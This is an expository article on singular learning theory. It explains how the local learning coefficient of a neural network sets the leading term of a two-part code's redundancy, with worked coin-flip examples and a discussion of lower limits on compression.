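# The local learning coefficient and how compactly a trained neural network can be described

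## What are a code length and a local learning coefficient?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its data. Other settings near those of a trained network predict almost as well. The local learning coefficient, written λ, is the rate at which the volume of those settings shrinks as we allow less extra loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to data compression by proving that it sets the leading term in the extra length of a certain kind of coded message.

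Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that statisticians judge a model by how short a description of the data it allows. His paper coined the term "minimum description length", according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019). Sumio Watanabe defined the learning coefficient for a whole model in 2001, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one trained network.

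### Predictions as codes

A code is an agreement between a sender and a receiver about which string of bits stands for which outcome. Suppose the outcomes are four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The sender can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split a continuous stream of bits into letters without separators. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, which is −log₂ p for a letter with probability p. They average 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 if every letter had a two-bit codeword.

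The lengths in that example follow a general rule. A codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of all bit strings, because no other codeword may begin with it. These fractions, like probabilities, cannot add up to more than one. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, therefore treats codes and distributions as interchangeable. Every distribution p gives a code with lengths −log₂ p(x), rounded up to whole bits, and every such code gives a distribution. If the sender encodes a long message as a single block, rounding adds at most one bit in total. With natural logarithms, the unit of code length is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

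A network can serve as a code because its outputs are probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually occur, and minus the logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per token. The average term is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise in training. A model with lower loss on a text therefore encodes it in fewer bits.

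Now let the outcomes follow a true distribution q while the sender uses the code for p. The average length per outcome is the cross-entropy

H(q, p) = Σ q(x) log 1/p(x).

It is smallest when p equals q. The surplus over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log q(x)/p(x),

which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. One of Grünwald's examples gives a feel for the sizes. Take a sequence of 10,000 binary digits in which zeros are about four times as common as ones. The code for a fair coin spends one bit on each digit, so 10,000 bits. The code for a coin that gives a one with probability 1/5 spends 0.722 bits per digit on average, about 7,219 bits in all. The difference of 0.278 bits per digit is the KL divergence between the two coins.

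The receiver can decode the shorter message only if she knows the bias. A two-part code therefore specifies a model first, then sends the data encoded with that model. With five bits, the sender can specify one of 32 evenly spaced values for the bias. The nearest value may miss the true bias by 1/64, which adds about 11 bits over the 10,000 digits, for a total overhead of 16 bits. Using seven bits reduces the cost of the mismatch to less than one bit, for a total of under 8. Using ten bits makes the mismatch negligible, but the overhead rises back to 10. This overhead, measured against a code built from the true distribution, is called the code's redundancy. Grünwald describes the same tradeoff in fitting a curve to points, where a higher-degree polynomial has more coefficients to send but leaves smaller errors to encode.

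Sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data. If they chose it afterwards, they could let the single digit 1 stand for whatever sequence occurred, and any data would have a one-bit description. With a code fixed in advance, large savings on random data are rare. Grünwald shows that the chance of shortening a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

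### The volume of nearly equal settings

When the sender uses seven bits for the bias, he names one of 128 intervals, each covering 1/128 of the range. The code length is again −log₂ p, where p is now the fraction of the parameter range that the interval covers. The same rule works for a network with many parameters. The sender doesn't need to specify the exact weights, because any setting that predicts nearly as well, within a given tolerance, will do. If these acceptable settings fill a fraction f of the volume of an agreed region, the sender needs log₂(1/f) bits to single them out.

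Lau and colleagues set this up as follows. Let w* be a setting at which the loss L has a local minimum, and draw a ball around w* small enough that no setting inside has lower loss. The excess loss of a setting w in the ball is L(w) − L(w*). Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose excess loss is below ε. If the network at w* matches the true distribution exactly, the excess loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one that w produces. As ε goes to zero, the volume obeys the law

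V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity, which controls a logarithmic correction. The law holds when the loss is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify the smaller region. Equivalently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that a small change to the parameters is more likely to raise the loss noticeably around a minimum with large λ.

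Four simple loss functions, each from a model of coin flips, show how λ and m arise. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads probability 1/2 + δ, the KL divergence is about 2δ² nats for small δ. Constant factors in the loss affect only c, so the cases below omit them. Each parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

Two coins, each with its own parameter, have chances of heads 1/2 + w₁/4 and 1/2 + w₂/4. The excess loss is proportional to w₁² + w₂². The settings with w₁² + w₂² < ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Halving ε halves the area, so it takes one more bit to specify a setting in the disc.

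In a model of one coin with two parameters, the chance of heads is 1/2 + w₁/4, and w₂ has no effect. The condition w₁² < ε holds on a strip of width 2√ε and area 4√ε that runs the full height of the square. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and halving ε adds half a bit to the code length.

**One coin whose bias is a product.** The chance of heads is 1/2 + w₁w₂/4, and the loss is w₁²w₂². By symmetry it is enough to measure the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. Write s for √ε, so that the condition becomes w₁w₂ < s. If w₁ is below s, every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of s. If w₁ lies between s and 1, w₂ can go up to s/w₁, and integrating s/w₁ from s to 1 gives s · ln(1/s). Four quarters together have area

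V(ε) = 4s(1 + ln 1/s) = 4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε).

For small ε the last term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The low-loss region is a cross lying along the two axes, and the logarithm arises because its arms widen towards the centre. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this loss to introduce the multiplicity. Halving ε adds slightly less than half a bit to the code length. The increase is 0.36 bits at ε = 0.01 and 0.44 bits at ε = 0.000001, and it approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks.

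A coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + w²/4, and the loss is w⁴. The values of w with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Halving ε adds a quarter of a bit to the code length.

| Excess loss | Volume below ε | λ | m | Bits to name the region at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.000001 | Bits per halving of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 20.3 | 1 |
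| w₁² (w₂ idle) | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | just under 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, the region for w₁²w₂² takes fewer bits to specify than the region for w⁴ at ε = 0.01, even though λ is twice as large for w₁²w₂². At ε = 10⁻⁶, the region for w⁴ takes two fewer bits. The coefficient describes the limit as ε goes to zero, and when ε is not very small, the constant and the logarithm can outweigh it.

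### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics mostly concerns regular models, in which different parameter settings give different distributions and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures, to second order, how steeply the model's predictions change in each parameter direction, so positive definiteness means that moving in any direction changes the predictions. Near the best setting, the excess loss is then a bowl of the form c₁u₁² + … + c_d·u_d² in suitably chosen axes, where d is the number of parameters and every coefficient is positive. The region where the excess loss is below ε is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(ε/cᵢ), and its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2, and each parameter adds half a bit to the code length whenever ε halves.

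Curvature has a fairly small effect on the code length. If one direction of the bowl becomes a hundred times steeper, the ellipsoid becomes ten times narrower in that direction, which adds 3.3 bits at every tolerance. The part of the code length that λ describes, by contrast, keeps growing as the tolerance falls. But in a regular model, λ is the same at every minimum and for every true distribution, so we learn nothing from it beyond the parameter count.

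A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. A common building block, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) explains that networks built from ReLUs are singular because ReLU(x) equals ReLU(αx)/α for every positive α. Multiplying all the weights going into a neuron by α and dividing the weights going out by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with ten inputs, 100 ReLU neurons, one output and no parameters besides its weights has 1,100 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 550. If every neuron is in use, rescaling gives the network 100 directions along which its function doesn't change, so λ is at most 500.

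Unused parts lower λ much further. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its ten incoming weights can take any values, a kind of freedom that Levine also describes. Adding such a neuron adds eleven parameters, which would raise λ by 5.5 in a regular model. Here they raise it by at most 1/2, because only the outgoing weight has to stay near zero. Degeneracy, the freedom to change parameters with little or no increase in loss, is widespread in practice. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that in trained deep networks the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, generally has a rank far below the number of parameters.

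The amount of freedom depends on what the network has learned. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) found that, in small networks, λ rises with the complexity of the true distribution relative to the model. This makes λ a candidate measure of a particular network's complexity, whereas d/2 can only describe an architecture.

Murfet and colleagues show that λ is half the difference between d and the number of flat directions when the remaining directions all curve quadratically, as in the second coin model. This formula does not hold in general, but *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a version of it for networks with polynomial activations. At points meeting a technical condition, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

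This count fails in general, for example for the loss w⁴. Its minimum is a single point with no flat direction through it, so the count would give 1/2. The correct value is 1/4, because w⁴ rises more slowly than w² near the minimum and so more parameter settings keep the loss under any small tolerance. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives two rules for combining losses that depend on separate parameters. The coefficient of a sum is the sum of the coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smallest of them. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ therefore has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Halving the number of parameters would give 1, and halving the number of directions with non-zero curvature would give 1/2. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) shows more generally that, for a model with d parameters, λ lies between (d−1)/2 and d/2 if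 the Fisher information falls short of full rank by at most one. Murfet and colleagues read 2λ as the effective number of parameters, which is 1.5 for w₁² + w₂⁴.

Second derivatives do not determine the local learning coefficient λ. At the origin, the Hessians of w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, use such pairs to argue against complexity measures based on the Hessian. They grant that its rank gives a lower bound on λ, but that bound is zero for both of these functions.

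Computing the local learning coefficient exactly requires analyzing the loss at the singular point, usually by changing variables so that the loss becomes a product of powers. This is hard even for shallow networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new bound for these networks because an earlier bound can be far from known values. For large networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling.

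The coefficient is more stable than raw volume under changes of coordinates. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can change V(ε) only by a bounded factor, so it alters c but does not change λ or m, as Lau and colleagues prove. Relabelling a network's parameters in this way therefore cannot make the network look simpler. Squaring a parameter can change λ, because squaring has no inverse around zero. For example, λ at the fair coin is 1/2 for a coin with bias 1/2 + w/4, but 1/4 for a coin with bias 1/2 + w²/4. Both models describe the same fair coin there, and two words are enough to name it. If λ can differ where the predictions are identical, does it tell us how short a description of a trained network could be, or how short an explanation of what the network does?

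## Why does the coefficient set the leading term of a code length?

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model, a family of distributions p_w with w ranging over a parameter region W. The sender wants to transmit n samples from a true distribution q that the model can represent. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code then has redundancy

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

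λ and m come from the volume law for settings that predict nearly as well as q. With high probability, the O(1) remainder stays within fixed bounds however large n becomes. Logarithms are natural unless a base is shown.

The paper uses m for both the multiplicity and a lower bound on the model's probabilities, and it once prints log log m instead of log log n. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, September 2026) restates the theorem with log log n. Murfet co-wrote both papers, and the later one still cites the 2025 preprint for the theorem.

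### From volumes to codewords

If a two-part message names a distribution p, its redundancy is the length of the codeword for p plus Σ log q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ), the extra length due to the mismatch between p and q. The codeword is awkward to design for neural networks because the designer has to choose a precision for the parameters, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out. Urdshals and colleagues round distributions instead of parameters.

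Fix a tolerance ε. The sender and receiver agree on a net, which is a finite list of distributions from the model such that every distribution in the model lies within KL divergence ε of one on the list. The codeword for a net point p* has length

log (volume of W / volume of the settings whose distributions lie within about ε of p*).

A distribution that many settings produce therefore gets a short codeword. The regions around neighbouring net points can overlap, so their shares of W may add up to more than one, in which case the codewords are too short to form a valid code. If the net points are at least a minimum distance apart, each setting lies in at most a fixed number of regions. Lengthening every codeword by the logarithm of that number then makes the code valid, and the added length does not grow with n.

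For example, the earlier coin, with chance of heads 1/2 + w²/4, has biases from 1/2 to 3/4. For n = 10,000, we can divide this range into 20 equal intervals and put a net point in the middle of each. Every bias is then within about 0.0001 nats of a net point, so the mismatch adds at most about one nat to the expected length of the whole message. Twenty codewords of equal length would take 4.3 bits each. Under the volume rule, the interval next to 1/2 gets a codeword of 2.2 bits because 22% of the values of w land in it. The interval next to 3/4 gets one of 5.3 bits because only 2.5% do.

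With a hundred times as many samples, the net needs ten times as many intervals. The codeword next to the fair coin grows by 1.7 bits, or 1/4 · log₂ 100, and the codeword next to 3/4 grows by 3.3 bits, or 1/2 · log₂ 100. The factors 1/4 and 1/2 are the learning coefficients of the two coins. So the redundancy of a single code, fixed before the data arrive, depends on the true distribution.

A regular model doesn't need volumes. Urdshals and colleagues note that a rectangular grid over the parameters, with spacing of order 1/√n, already gives a redundancy of (d/2) log n. The same grid would also use (d/2) log n nats for a singular model, because every grid point has its own codeword, even where thousands of points make the same predictions. For the coin with an idle second parameter and a million samples, sending both coordinates to a precision of one part in a thousand takes 20 bits, half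 of which describe the idle parameter.

### Choosing the tolerance

With tolerance ε, the codeword takes about λ log(1/ε) nats and the mismatch adds at most about nε nats on average. The sum λ log(1/ε) + nε is smallest at ε = λ/n. Choosing a different constant multiple of 1/n changes only the remainder, so the proof can use ε = a/n for any fixed a.

With λ = 500 and a million samples, setting ε = λ/n means the mismatch adds at most about 500 nats. Making the net a hundred times coarser shortens the codeword by 500 · log 100, about 2,300 nats, but allows a mismatch of up to 50,000 nats. Making it a hundred times finer lengthens the codeword by 2,300 nats and reduces the mismatch by less than 500. Urdshals and colleagues add that even an infinitely fine net would leave some mismatch, because the sender has only n samples from which to estimate q, and the best-fitting distribution differs from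 q by a KL divergence of order 1/n.

The volume law applies to settings near q, but the codeword length depends on settings near the net point p*. The two volumes are comparable if every probability in the model stays above a fixed positive number, because the KL divergence then lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance between the distributions. Settings within ε of p* are therefore within a constant multiple of ε of q, and vice versa, and this constant changes the volume by at most a bounded factor. The lower bound on probabilities also limits chance fluctuations. When p* is within order 1/n of q, the variance of log q(x)/p*(x) is also of order 1/n, so the variance of its sum over n samples does not grow with n.

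The sender does not know q, so he cannot look up the net point nearest to it. He can instead try every net point and send the shortest message, which is at most as long as the message using that nearest point. Urdshals and colleagues use the net point nearest to the sender's best-fitting distribution, which gives a redundancy of the same order. We then put ε = a/n into the volume law, c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), and take minus the logarithm. The factor ε^λ gives λ log n, the logarithmic factor gives −(m − 1) log log n, and c, a and the volume of W go into the remainder.

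The coin with unknown bias from the previous section fits this formula. It has λ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, so the leading term is 6.6 bits, close to the seven bits of precision that worked well there.

### Codes that do not name a distribution

The sender and receiver can also average the probability of the whole message over all settings in W, weighted by an agreed prior density φ, and use the code for that average. The length of this mixture code is the Bayes free energy,

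F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) · p_w(x₁) ⋯ p_w(x_n) dw.

Levine gives Watanabe's expansion of F_n, which adds the same λ log n − (m − 1) log log n to the code length under q. These terms again come from a volume. A setting with excess loss K assigns the message a probability smaller than q does by a factor of roughly e^(−nK), so settings with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing. The mixture's probability for the message is therefore about the probability under q times the share of the prior at tolerance 1/n. The two-part code is longer than the mixture code by at most a bounded amount here, although *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* describes two-part codes as generally suboptimal among codes of this sort.

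The two-part code is limited in practice because the sender must know n to choose the tolerance. Troiani and Murfet construct one fixed program that generates random samples and works for every n. The program starts with the whole parameter region as its current cell. From time to time, it divides the cell by halving every side and moves to one of the pieces, chosen with probability proportional to its prior mass. It draws each sample from the distribution at the centre of the current cell. In their two-parameter example, it moves to a quarter of the square before the second sample, makes two further moves before the third, and stays in the same cell for the fourth. The cells shrink fast enough that using the centre changes the log-probability of sample t by at most 1/t² nats, so the total error is at most π²/6, or about 1.64 nats. The probability that the program outputs a given message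 defines a code, and for every message its length is within this bound of the mixture code's.

Variational methods replace the exact posterior distribution over parameters with one in which groups of parameters are independent. Watanabe noted in his 2022 survey that, in singular models, the resulting free energy has a coefficient of log n that differs from the learning coefficient. The theorem gives the length of one code but does not determine whether a shorter one exists.

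### How large the terms are

For λ = 500 and n = 10⁶, the leading term is 500 · log₂ 10⁶, about 9,970 bits, or 0.01 bits per sample. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000 and a leading term of about 10 million bits, or 10 bits per sample. The multiplicity m has little effect at this scale, since each unit above 1 reduces the code length by 3.8 bits.

The remainder is harder to dismiss. It does not grow with n, but it can grow with the number of parameters. For regular models, Troiani and Murfet quote a classical bound on the expected redundancy of the mixture code,

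log 1/φ(w₀) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(w₀) + o(1),

where w₀ is the true setting, I(w₀) is the Fisher information there and o(1) vanishes as n grows. With a million samples, (d/2) log n comes to 6.9 nats per parameter. If the eigenvalues of the Fisher information were typically around one in a million, the determinant term would come to −6.9 nats per parameter and cancel it. In such a model a million samples would hardly determine the parameters at all, and n would have to be much larger before the leading term described the code length. So the figures of 9,970 bits and 10 million bits compare how two code lengths grow, and the actual messages could be closer in length or further apart.

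### The assumptions, and which of them language models break

The proof requires a finite set of possible outcomes, independent samples from one distribution, a model that contains the true distribution, a compact parameter region, a real-analytic loss and probabilities bounded away from zero. Urdshals and colleagues regard the finite set of outcomes as a convenience. Compactness is also harmless, because a computer's number format limits the size of every weight. The loss of a ReLU network may not be analytic, but Levine notes that modern transformers often use smooth alternatives such as GELU, which is analytic.

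Language models break the independence assumption if each token counts as a sample, since each word depends on the words before it. Urdshals and colleagues therefore treat a whole context window as one sample, which is 2,048 tokens for the Pythia models whose compression they measured. This fits pretraining when the developer feeds in shuffled chunks of text, but it does not cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or a model's ability to continue a given prompt at length. Some results extend to dependent data. For example, *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (2014) derives the redundancy of mixture codes for Markov chains, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. Such results usually require some form of ergodicity, meaning roughly that one long sample reveals the long-run statistics of the process. Urdshals and colleagues think natural language probably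 violates this condition.

Probably no setting of a network's weights reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. If the best setting has KL divergence D from the truth, every code based on the model has an additional redundancy of about nD, which eventually far exceeds λ log n. The theory can still describe the redundancy relative to the best distribution in the model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proves an asymptotic expansion of the free energy that also covers true distributions outside the model. That extension requires a condition on the variance of the log-probabilities, which implies that all the best settings make the same predictions. Without this condition, two different distributions could be equally close to the truth, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) finds that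 the free energy then gains a new term.

Treating context windows as samples helps with independence but makes the lower bound on probabilities nearly useless. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^9,623 possible windows of 2,048 tokens, so the least likely window has a probability of at most about 10^(−9,623). The proof multiplies the tolerance by constants that include the reciprocal of the lower bound. A factor of that size can change the bound on the codeword's length by 22,000 · λ nats, while λ log n is only about 14 · λ nats for a million samples. The true remainder may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't usefully limit it for language models.

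### The whole model and one trained network

The λ in the theorem is the global coefficient, which depends on the true distribution and the whole model. The length of the codeword for a net point depends on the total volume of settings that make nearly the same predictions, wherever they lie in W. As the tolerance falls, the part of this volume that shrinks most slowly dominates, so the global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the settings that produce q. Training ends at one setting, where the local coefficient may be larger than the global one.

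If a fair coin is modelled with chance of heads 1/2 + w₁w₂²/4, the excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) both give a fair coin. Near (1/2, 0), only w₂ affects the loss to leading order, and the loss grows like w₂⁴, so the local coefficient is 1/4. Near (0, 1/2), the loss grows like w₁², so the local coefficient is 1/2. The global coefficient is 1/4, so with a million samples the leading term of the code length is 5 bits, even if training ended at (0, 1/2), where the local coefficient would give 10 bits.

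If W is restricted to a small ball around the trained setting w*, the same construction gives a leading term of λ(w*) log n. This term describes how the message grows with n once sender and receiver have agreed on the ball. If the receiver has never seen the trained network, the sender must also tell her where the ball is. That takes a fixed number of bits, so it doesn't change the leading term as n goes to infinity. But for a network with a million parameters, even saying which half of its range each parameter lies in takes a million bits, about a hundred times the 9,970 bits computed for λ = 500.

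### How the preferred solution changes with more data

A network's loss can have several local minima that differ in both loss and local coefficient. If the sender encodes n samples using the neighbourhood of a minimum with loss L and coefficient λ, the message is about nL + λ log n long. The loss term grows faster with n than the coefficient term, so which minimum gives the shortest message can depend on the amount of data.

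Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complex one has λ = 100 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per sample. The simple solution's higher loss adds 0.001 · n nats to its code length, and the complex solution's larger coefficient adds 90 · log n nats to its code length.

| Samples | Extra cost of the simple solution (nats) | Extra cost of the complex solution (nats) | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|
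| 10,000 | 10 | 829 | simple, by 819 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,036 | simple, by 936 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,243 | simple, by 243 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,451 | complex, by 8,549 |

The simple solution's advantage in code length grows until n reaches 90,000, then shrinks to zero near n = 1.26 million. Each further sample adds 0.001 nats to the simple solution's code length and 90/n nats to the complex solution's, and 90/n falls below 0.001 once n passes 90,000.

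The remainders can move the crossing considerably. If the complex solution's remainder were 100 nats larger, the crossing would come about 108,000 samples later. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which studies this competition for models whose parameters encode computer programs, warns that the lower-order terms may be significant and treats λ as a starting point for the theory.

The crossing also depends on what counts as a sample. Suppose the loss advantage is 0.001 nats per token and each sample is a window of 2,048 tokens. The advantage is then about 2 nats per sample, and the formula gives a crossing at 241 windows, or roughly 490,000 tokens. If each token is a sample instead, the crossing is at 1.26 million tokens. With only 241 samples and a coefficient of 100, there is little reason to trust the asymptotic formula.

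*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar tradeoff to explain which patterns networks learn. It models a network as an optimal two-part compressor of its training labels, and finds that the best solution moves from simple patterns to more complex and more predictive ones as the dataset grows. Actual training may not follow the shortest code. In the free-energy theory, a Bayesian posterior shifts towards the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to do the same. Urdshals and colleagues cite experiments on a toy network in which the loss falls while the estimated coefficient rises, both when a Bayesian learner receives more data and when gradient descent runs for longer on a fixed dataset. So far, theory accounts only for the Bayesian result.

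## Does the result limit how short a description of the network can be?

The coding theorem shows that a code with redundancy of about λ log n exists. This puts an upper bound on the length of the shortest message, since some other code may do better. A fundamental limit of compression has to be a lower bound, a length that no code can beat, so the theorem does not supply the limits that Urdshals and colleagues hope better estimates of the coefficient will reveal.

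The description one code produces can be much longer than the shortest possible. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Ollivier and Blier (2018) used several codes to compress training data with neural networks, counting the bits needed for the parameters. Variational codes compressed the data surprisingly badly, although they are built to minimise the total length, while simple incremental codes, which never send the parameters, compressed it very well.

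The redundancy for any single distribution has no useful lower limit. Suppose the sender and receiver agree that a first bit of 0 means "the coin is fair" and a first bit of 1 means that a codeword from their old code follows. The redundancy for a fair coin is then one bit, however many tosses there are, and the redundancy for every other coin rises by one bit. By comparison, in the model where the chance of heads is 1/2 + w²/4, the leading term of the volume-based code's redundancy is 5 bits for a million tosses of a fair coin.

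The same trick works for infinitely many distributions at once. Grünwald describes a code that uses about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits to encode the whole number k. If we list the possible biases as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, the bias 1/5 is sixth, so it takes 6.2 bits to specify. The redundancy for that bias stays at 6.2 bits for any number of tosses n, while the usual ½ log₂ n exceeds 6.2 bits after about 5,200 tosses. Every fraction gets a bounded redundancy this way, and there are fractions arbitrarily close to every bias.

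### Rissanen's lower limit

A lower limit can still hold for most distributions in a model. Rissanen proved one for regular models. As *Information theory and superefficiency* (Barron and Hengartner, 1998) summarises it, the redundancy of any code is asymptotically at least (d/2) log n, except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. A set of measure zero has no volume, like a point on a line or a line in a square.

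Counting codewords shows why. With a million tosses, the sender can distinguish roughly a thousand biases, because estimates of the bias scatter by about one part in a thousand. At most 2^L codewords can have L bits or fewer, so at most 32 of the thousand biases can have codewords of five bits or fewer. Most need about ten bits, which is ½ log₂ n for n tosses. With d parameters there are roughly n^(d/2) distinguishable distributions, and most need codewords of about (d/2) log₂ n bits.

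Barron and Hengartner use this limit to prove that the parameter values at which any estimator can beat the usual accuracy form a negligible set, just as the fractions do in the example above. For instance, an estimator that reports "exactly fair" whenever the data look nearly fair will beat the usual accuracy when the coin is fair.

The singular points of a model usually form a negligible set too. In the model with chance of heads 1/2 + w²/4, every setting except w = 0 has λ = 1/2, which equals d/2, and Rissanen's limit holds for almost all of these settings. The fair coin at w = 0 has λ = 1/4, and the volume-based code achieves ¼ log n there. The limit therefore fails at w = 0, which is allowed because a single point is negligible.

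Other reasonable codes have different redundancies for the same coin. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) reviews the normalised maximum-likelihood code, which minimises the worst-case extra length compared with the best distribution in hindsight. It assigns each message a probability proportional to the highest probability that any distribution in the model gives it. This maximum depends only on which distributions the model contains, so replacing w by w² does not change the code. For a fair coin and a million tosses, the leading term of its redundancy is 10 bits, against 5 for the volume-based code and 1 for the code with a special bit for fairness. The coefficient of 1/4 therefore depends on both the code and the parametrisation.

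Some models are singular everywhere, so Rissanen's theorem does not apply to them directly, but we can often remove their redundant parameters first. The ReLU network from the first section has ten inputs, 100 neurons and 1,100 weights, and each neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. Fixing the scale of each neuron leaves 1,000 parameters, and at almost all settings a small change to any of them changes the function. The counting argument then gives a lower limit of about 500 log n for almost all settings, which matches the local learning coefficient of 500 at those settings.

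In this network, settings with λ below 500 have measure zero. They include settings where some neurons have outgoing weights of exactly zero. The limit therefore does not cover the networks whose low coefficients would suggest that they are simple.

A practical code can beat λ log n on some of these. *Hierarchical Universal Coding* (Feder and Merhav, 1998) studies senders who know several classes of distributions but not which class the data come from. The sender can name the class and then use a code designed for it. For example, the classes could be ReLU networks, with one class for each size from 1 to 100 neurons, and the data could come from a typical network with ten.

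Specifying the width takes 6.6 bits. A ten-neuron network has 110 weights, or 100 after fixing the scales, which add about 50 log n to the redundancy. In the 100-neuron model, the same function leaves 90 neurons unused, and each adds up to 1/2 to the coefficient, raising it from 50 to as much as 95. If the coefficient is 95, the leading terms for a million samples are about 1,890 bits for the volume-based code and 1,000 bits for the code that includes the width, and the gap grows with n.

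### A limit for networks drawn from a prior

Feder and Merhav also prove a lower limit that does not require a regular model. They compare every code with the previous section's prior-weighted mixture code, whose length is the Bayes free energy. The mixture code's redundancy has the same leading term, λ log n, as the two-part code's.

The mixture code is a strong standard of comparison because, as Grünwald shows, it is never longer than a two-part code that uses the same prior. This follows from the fact that a sum of probabilities is at least as large as its largest term. In regular models, the best two-part code is only slightly longer than the mixture code. *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences* (2011) derives an extra length of log Γ(d/2 + 1) − (d/2) log(d/(2e)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With 1,000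 parameters, this is about 5.8 bits.

Feder and Merhav's theorem says that, for any prior and any rival code, the settings at which the rival's expected length is more than k bits shorter than the mixture code's have a total prior mass of at most 2^(−k). Write M(x) for the mixture code's length on message x, and L(x) for the rival's. The mixture's probability for x is 2^(−M(x)), and the fractions 2^(−L(x)) used up by the rival's codewords cannot add up to more than one. So

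1 ≥ Σ 2^(−L(x)) = Σ 2^(−M(x)) · 2^(M(x) − L(x)).

The right-hand side is the average of 2 to the power of the rival's saving, over settings drawn from the prior and messages drawn from each setting's distribution. For a fixed setting, averaging the saving over messages before taking the power cannot increase this quantity. A positive quantity whose average is at most one exceeds 2^k with probability at most 2^(−k), which proves the theorem. *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution* (2009) finds that a computable mixture code is also optimal for individual long messages, again for almost all parameters under the prior.

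The same argument limits how short a network's codeword can be. Suppose the parameter region is divided into cells, each with its own codeword, and a network is drawn at random from the prior. If its cell has prior mass π, the codeword matched to the prior has length −log₂ π. If another code gives that cell a codeword of length ℓ that is at least k bits shorter, then π is at most 2^(−k) · 2^(−ℓ). The fractions 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most one, so the cells with such a saving have total prior mass at most 2^(−k). For k = 20, the chance of drawing a network from one of these cells is below one in a million.

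In the earlier example with 10,000 tosses and 20 intervals, the interval next to a bias of 3/4 had a codeword of 5.3 bits. Another code could save 4.3 bits by giving this interval a one-bit codeword. Under the inequality, savings of that size can occur in at most 5% of draws. A setting drawn from the prior lands in this interval 2.5% of the time, which is within that limit. A code that saves bits on this interval must also use longer codewords for other intervals.

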